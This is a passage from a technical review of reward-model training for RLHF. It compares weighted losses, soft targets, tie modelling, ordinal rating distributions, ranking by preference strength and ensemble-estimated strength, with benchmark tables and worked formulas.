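| Weight | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.7% | 85.7% |

The weighted loss was best from both starting points. It has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times, and unlike a margin, it doesn't require a lead of any particular size. When training started from the chatbot, most of its advantage over the plain loss came from Chat-Hard and safety, while the plain loss was better on reasoning. Chat-Hard has fewer than 500 pairs, so an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of almost 4 points, and the researchers reported one result per setting. Chance is a less likely explanation because the weighted loss was best in both tests, but the tests used the same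 training and test pairs.

The ratings model scored 93.0% before learning from any comparisons. Ratings and weighted comparisons were thus about equally useful separately, and better together.

#### Uneven steps and uneven noise

Setting m to 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better". Khorasani and colleagues stress that their check of HelpSteer3 does not establish this. They also argue that judgments are noisier for some prompts than for others, for instance when a request is unclear. In their model, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

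1/(1 + exp(−d/q)),

where d is the first answer's lead and q is the amount of noise for that prompt. A lead of 2 gives 88% when q = 1 but only 73% when q = 2. The same strength label may therefore call for a different lead on different prompts. From a single comparison, no method can tell a small difference in quality from a large amount of noise, so they estimate q with a small network that learns from all the prompts together.

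They tested the idea in direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. When a reward model scored responses to 800 prompts, a chatbot trained with the estimated noise levels beat one trained with a constant level 57.7% of the time. The experiment did not measure whether using estimated noise levels makes reward models more accurate.

### Soft targets

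Liu, Pan and colleagues' theory for soft targets rests on the single assumption that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, A, and the possible labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, the assumption holds when 60% of annotators choose A and 40% call it a tie, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Finer labels then have the same average but vary less. For this pair, the variance is 0.16 when annotators can choose only A or B, and 0.06 when they can also choose a tie. If "slightly better" had a target of exactly 0.8 and everyone chose it, the variance would be zero. The researchers prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee about accuracy on new data, though the improvement may be zero.

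They tested the theory in the simulation used for the logistic and hinge losses, converting the exact preference probabilities into coarser labels. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 1B, held-out | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
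| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties raised RewardBench accuracy by more than 3 points for both models, and five levels added less than 1 point. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed. The RewardBench gains are much larger than those from human strength labels, probably because the simulated annotators satisfied the assumption exactly. A cautious person who answers "slightly better" to everything would pull every target towards 0.5, and someone who exaggerates would push them away from 0.5.

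The researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This would give everyone the same scale, but annotators would have to guess other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

### Ties

In a second simulation, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and replaced some with ties, which had a target of 0.5.

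| Share of ties | Llama 1B, held-out | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Including some tied pairs in training improved accuracy on held-out pairs, but there was no clear pattern on RewardBench. Training on ties alone failed because giving every answer the same score fits them perfectly. Ties had a larger effect on calibration than on accuracy. Measured against the exact preference probabilities, Gemma's logistic loss was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. Always predicting 50% would give 0.69. Without ties the model was extremely overconfident, and adding them kept its scores closer together.

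The Rao-Kupper model instead gives ties a probability of their own. If A leads B by d, then

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + λ × exp(−d)),

P(B preferred) = 1/(1 + λ × exp(d)),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The constant λ is at least 1, and a larger value makes ties more common. With λ = 2, two equally good answers each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If A leads by 2, A wins 79% of the time, B wins 6%, and they tie 15%.

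For a pair with a winner, the loss under this model is log(1 + exp(−(d − log λ))), a logistic loss with a margin of log λ. Unlike Meta's version, this model keeps tied pairs in the data, and they pull scores back together. A margin loss without ties lacks this opposing pull, which helps to explain why margins inflate scores.

Liu, Pan and colleagues object that λ is an extra setting to tune, that five levels of preference would require more such settings, and that a reward model does not need to predict ties. The tuning objection is weak because statisticians routinely estimate λ along with the scores. The objection about ties is stronger for a developer who only wants to pick the best answer. Soft targets handle any number of levels without extra parameters, if someone chooses sensible target values.

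### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes what the reward model produces. For each answer, a language model gives a probability to every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that people prefer A is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

P(A preferred) = sum over ratings r of P(A has rating r) × P(B has a rating below r).

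Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3, A's probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and B's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A gets a higher rating than B with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. A wide distribution can represent uncertainty, and one with two peaks can represent disagreement between people. But training on comparisons alone pushes the model to move all of A's probability to the top rating and all of B's to the bottom, much as the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows.

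To counter this, the researchers labelled each answer as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to keep its ratings in the matching part of the scale. The next table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, then on the three other than RewardBench. The researchers prefer the second average because RewardBench is known to be contaminated, meaning that some of its test material appears in training data.

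| Model size | Four benchmarks, without quality labels | With them | Without RewardBench, without quality labels | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.4% | 70.3% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| 14 billion | 72.6% | 72.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 32 billion | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| 72 billion | 73.1% | 73.8% | 67.6% | 68.6% |

The quality labels made a difference of at most 1 point in either direction. They may still be worth collecting because they give a score meaning outside its pair. A developer can then reject answers below some level, which Bradley-Terry scores don't allow.

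### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* uses the order of strength labels without assigning them numerical values. It sorts several comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model so that the gaps in reward between preferred and rejected responses follow the same order. To allow for people who use the scale differently, it can restrict each ranking to comparisons by the same annotator.

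For two comparisons, where d₁ is the lead in the stronger one and d₂ the lead in the weaker one, the loss is

−log(exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1)) − log(exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1)).

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero, ranked last, so the loss also pushes both leads above zero. The loss is 1.24 if the leads are 1 for the stronger preference and 0 for the weaker, and 1.86 if they are swapped. The plain logistic loss is 1.01 in both cases. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the logistic loss, so pairs without a strength label can stay in the training data.

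The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref and repeated the experiment with 30 random splits. They tried several measures of strength.

- Agreement between each pair's four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched Bradley-Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- The annotators' own labels, "slightly" or "clearly" better, raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
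- Response times, on the theory that people answer faster when they have a strong preference, did poorly.

The annotators also had to give reasons and judge several qualities separately, which probably obscured the link between time and strength. The strength labels had only two levels, so many comparisons could not be ranked against each other. Each label was also a single opinion, whereas each label in HelpSteer2-Preference was the average of three similar judgments. That could explain why strength helped there and made little difference here.

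The 3.0-point gain is the largest in this group of experiments with human data, but it requires paying four people to judge every pair. The main experiment did not include a model trained on the share of votes as a soft target, which is a simpler way to use the same information. The gain may come from knowing how many people agreed rather than from the ranking loss. On MultiPref's own test pairs, even random rankings did better than Bradley-Terry trained for the same three epochs, so part of the method's benefit there was regularisation. Only informative rankings helped on RewardBench 2.

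### Strength estimated by reward models

Most datasets don't label how strong each preference is, but developers can estimate this from reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, each with the data in a different order. They measured the strength of a preference by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaging the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the opposite label.

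They then asked GPT-4 to judge the validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In one pair with a strong positive estimate (9.16), the preferred answer refused to give a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied it.

The researchers also divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each.

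| Training data, from lowest estimated strength | Accuracy on validation pairs |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | below 50% |
| 20% to 40% | about 50% |
| Top 60% | clearly above 50% |

Training on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences did not give the best results. The training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to superficial patterns in these pairs. Soft targets prevented this, and combining them with a margin worked even better. A margin alone helped only slightly on these pairs, where the score gaps were already large.

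On the full dataset, the researchers used the estimated strength itself as the margin, so suspicious pairs got a negative margin, which weakened their influence. For a pair with an estimated strength of −5.86, a model that scores the rejected answer 5.86 higher would receive a push of 0.997 under the plain loss but only 0.5 with the margin. The margin alone still did not prevent overfitting to wrong labels. Accuracy on the original validation pairs peaked at about 4,500 training steps and then fell, as it did for the plain loss. Reversing the suspicious labels or replacing them with soft targets gave more stable results. Chatbots trained without the usual penalty for moving away from their original behaviour also changed more steadily with the corrected reward models.

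Another option is to discard weak preferences. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label comparisons for training a larger one. On HH-RLHF, training on the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident scored 67.7%, compared with 65.9% for all its labels and 64.4% for human labels. A separate reward model produced these scores, so they may favour training data that reflects preferences language models label confidently over what people prefer.

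Estimated strength has a similar weakness. The ten reward models learned from the same comparisons and may share mistakes. Agreement with GPT-4 does not show that a human label was wrong. If 30% of people sincerely prefer shorter answers, the models will learn the majority's preference and give many of the minority's choices a negative strength. Reversing those labels would make the dataset more consistent by removing real disagreement. It would also remove many of the fine-grained pairs on which a more accurate reward model could still improve.
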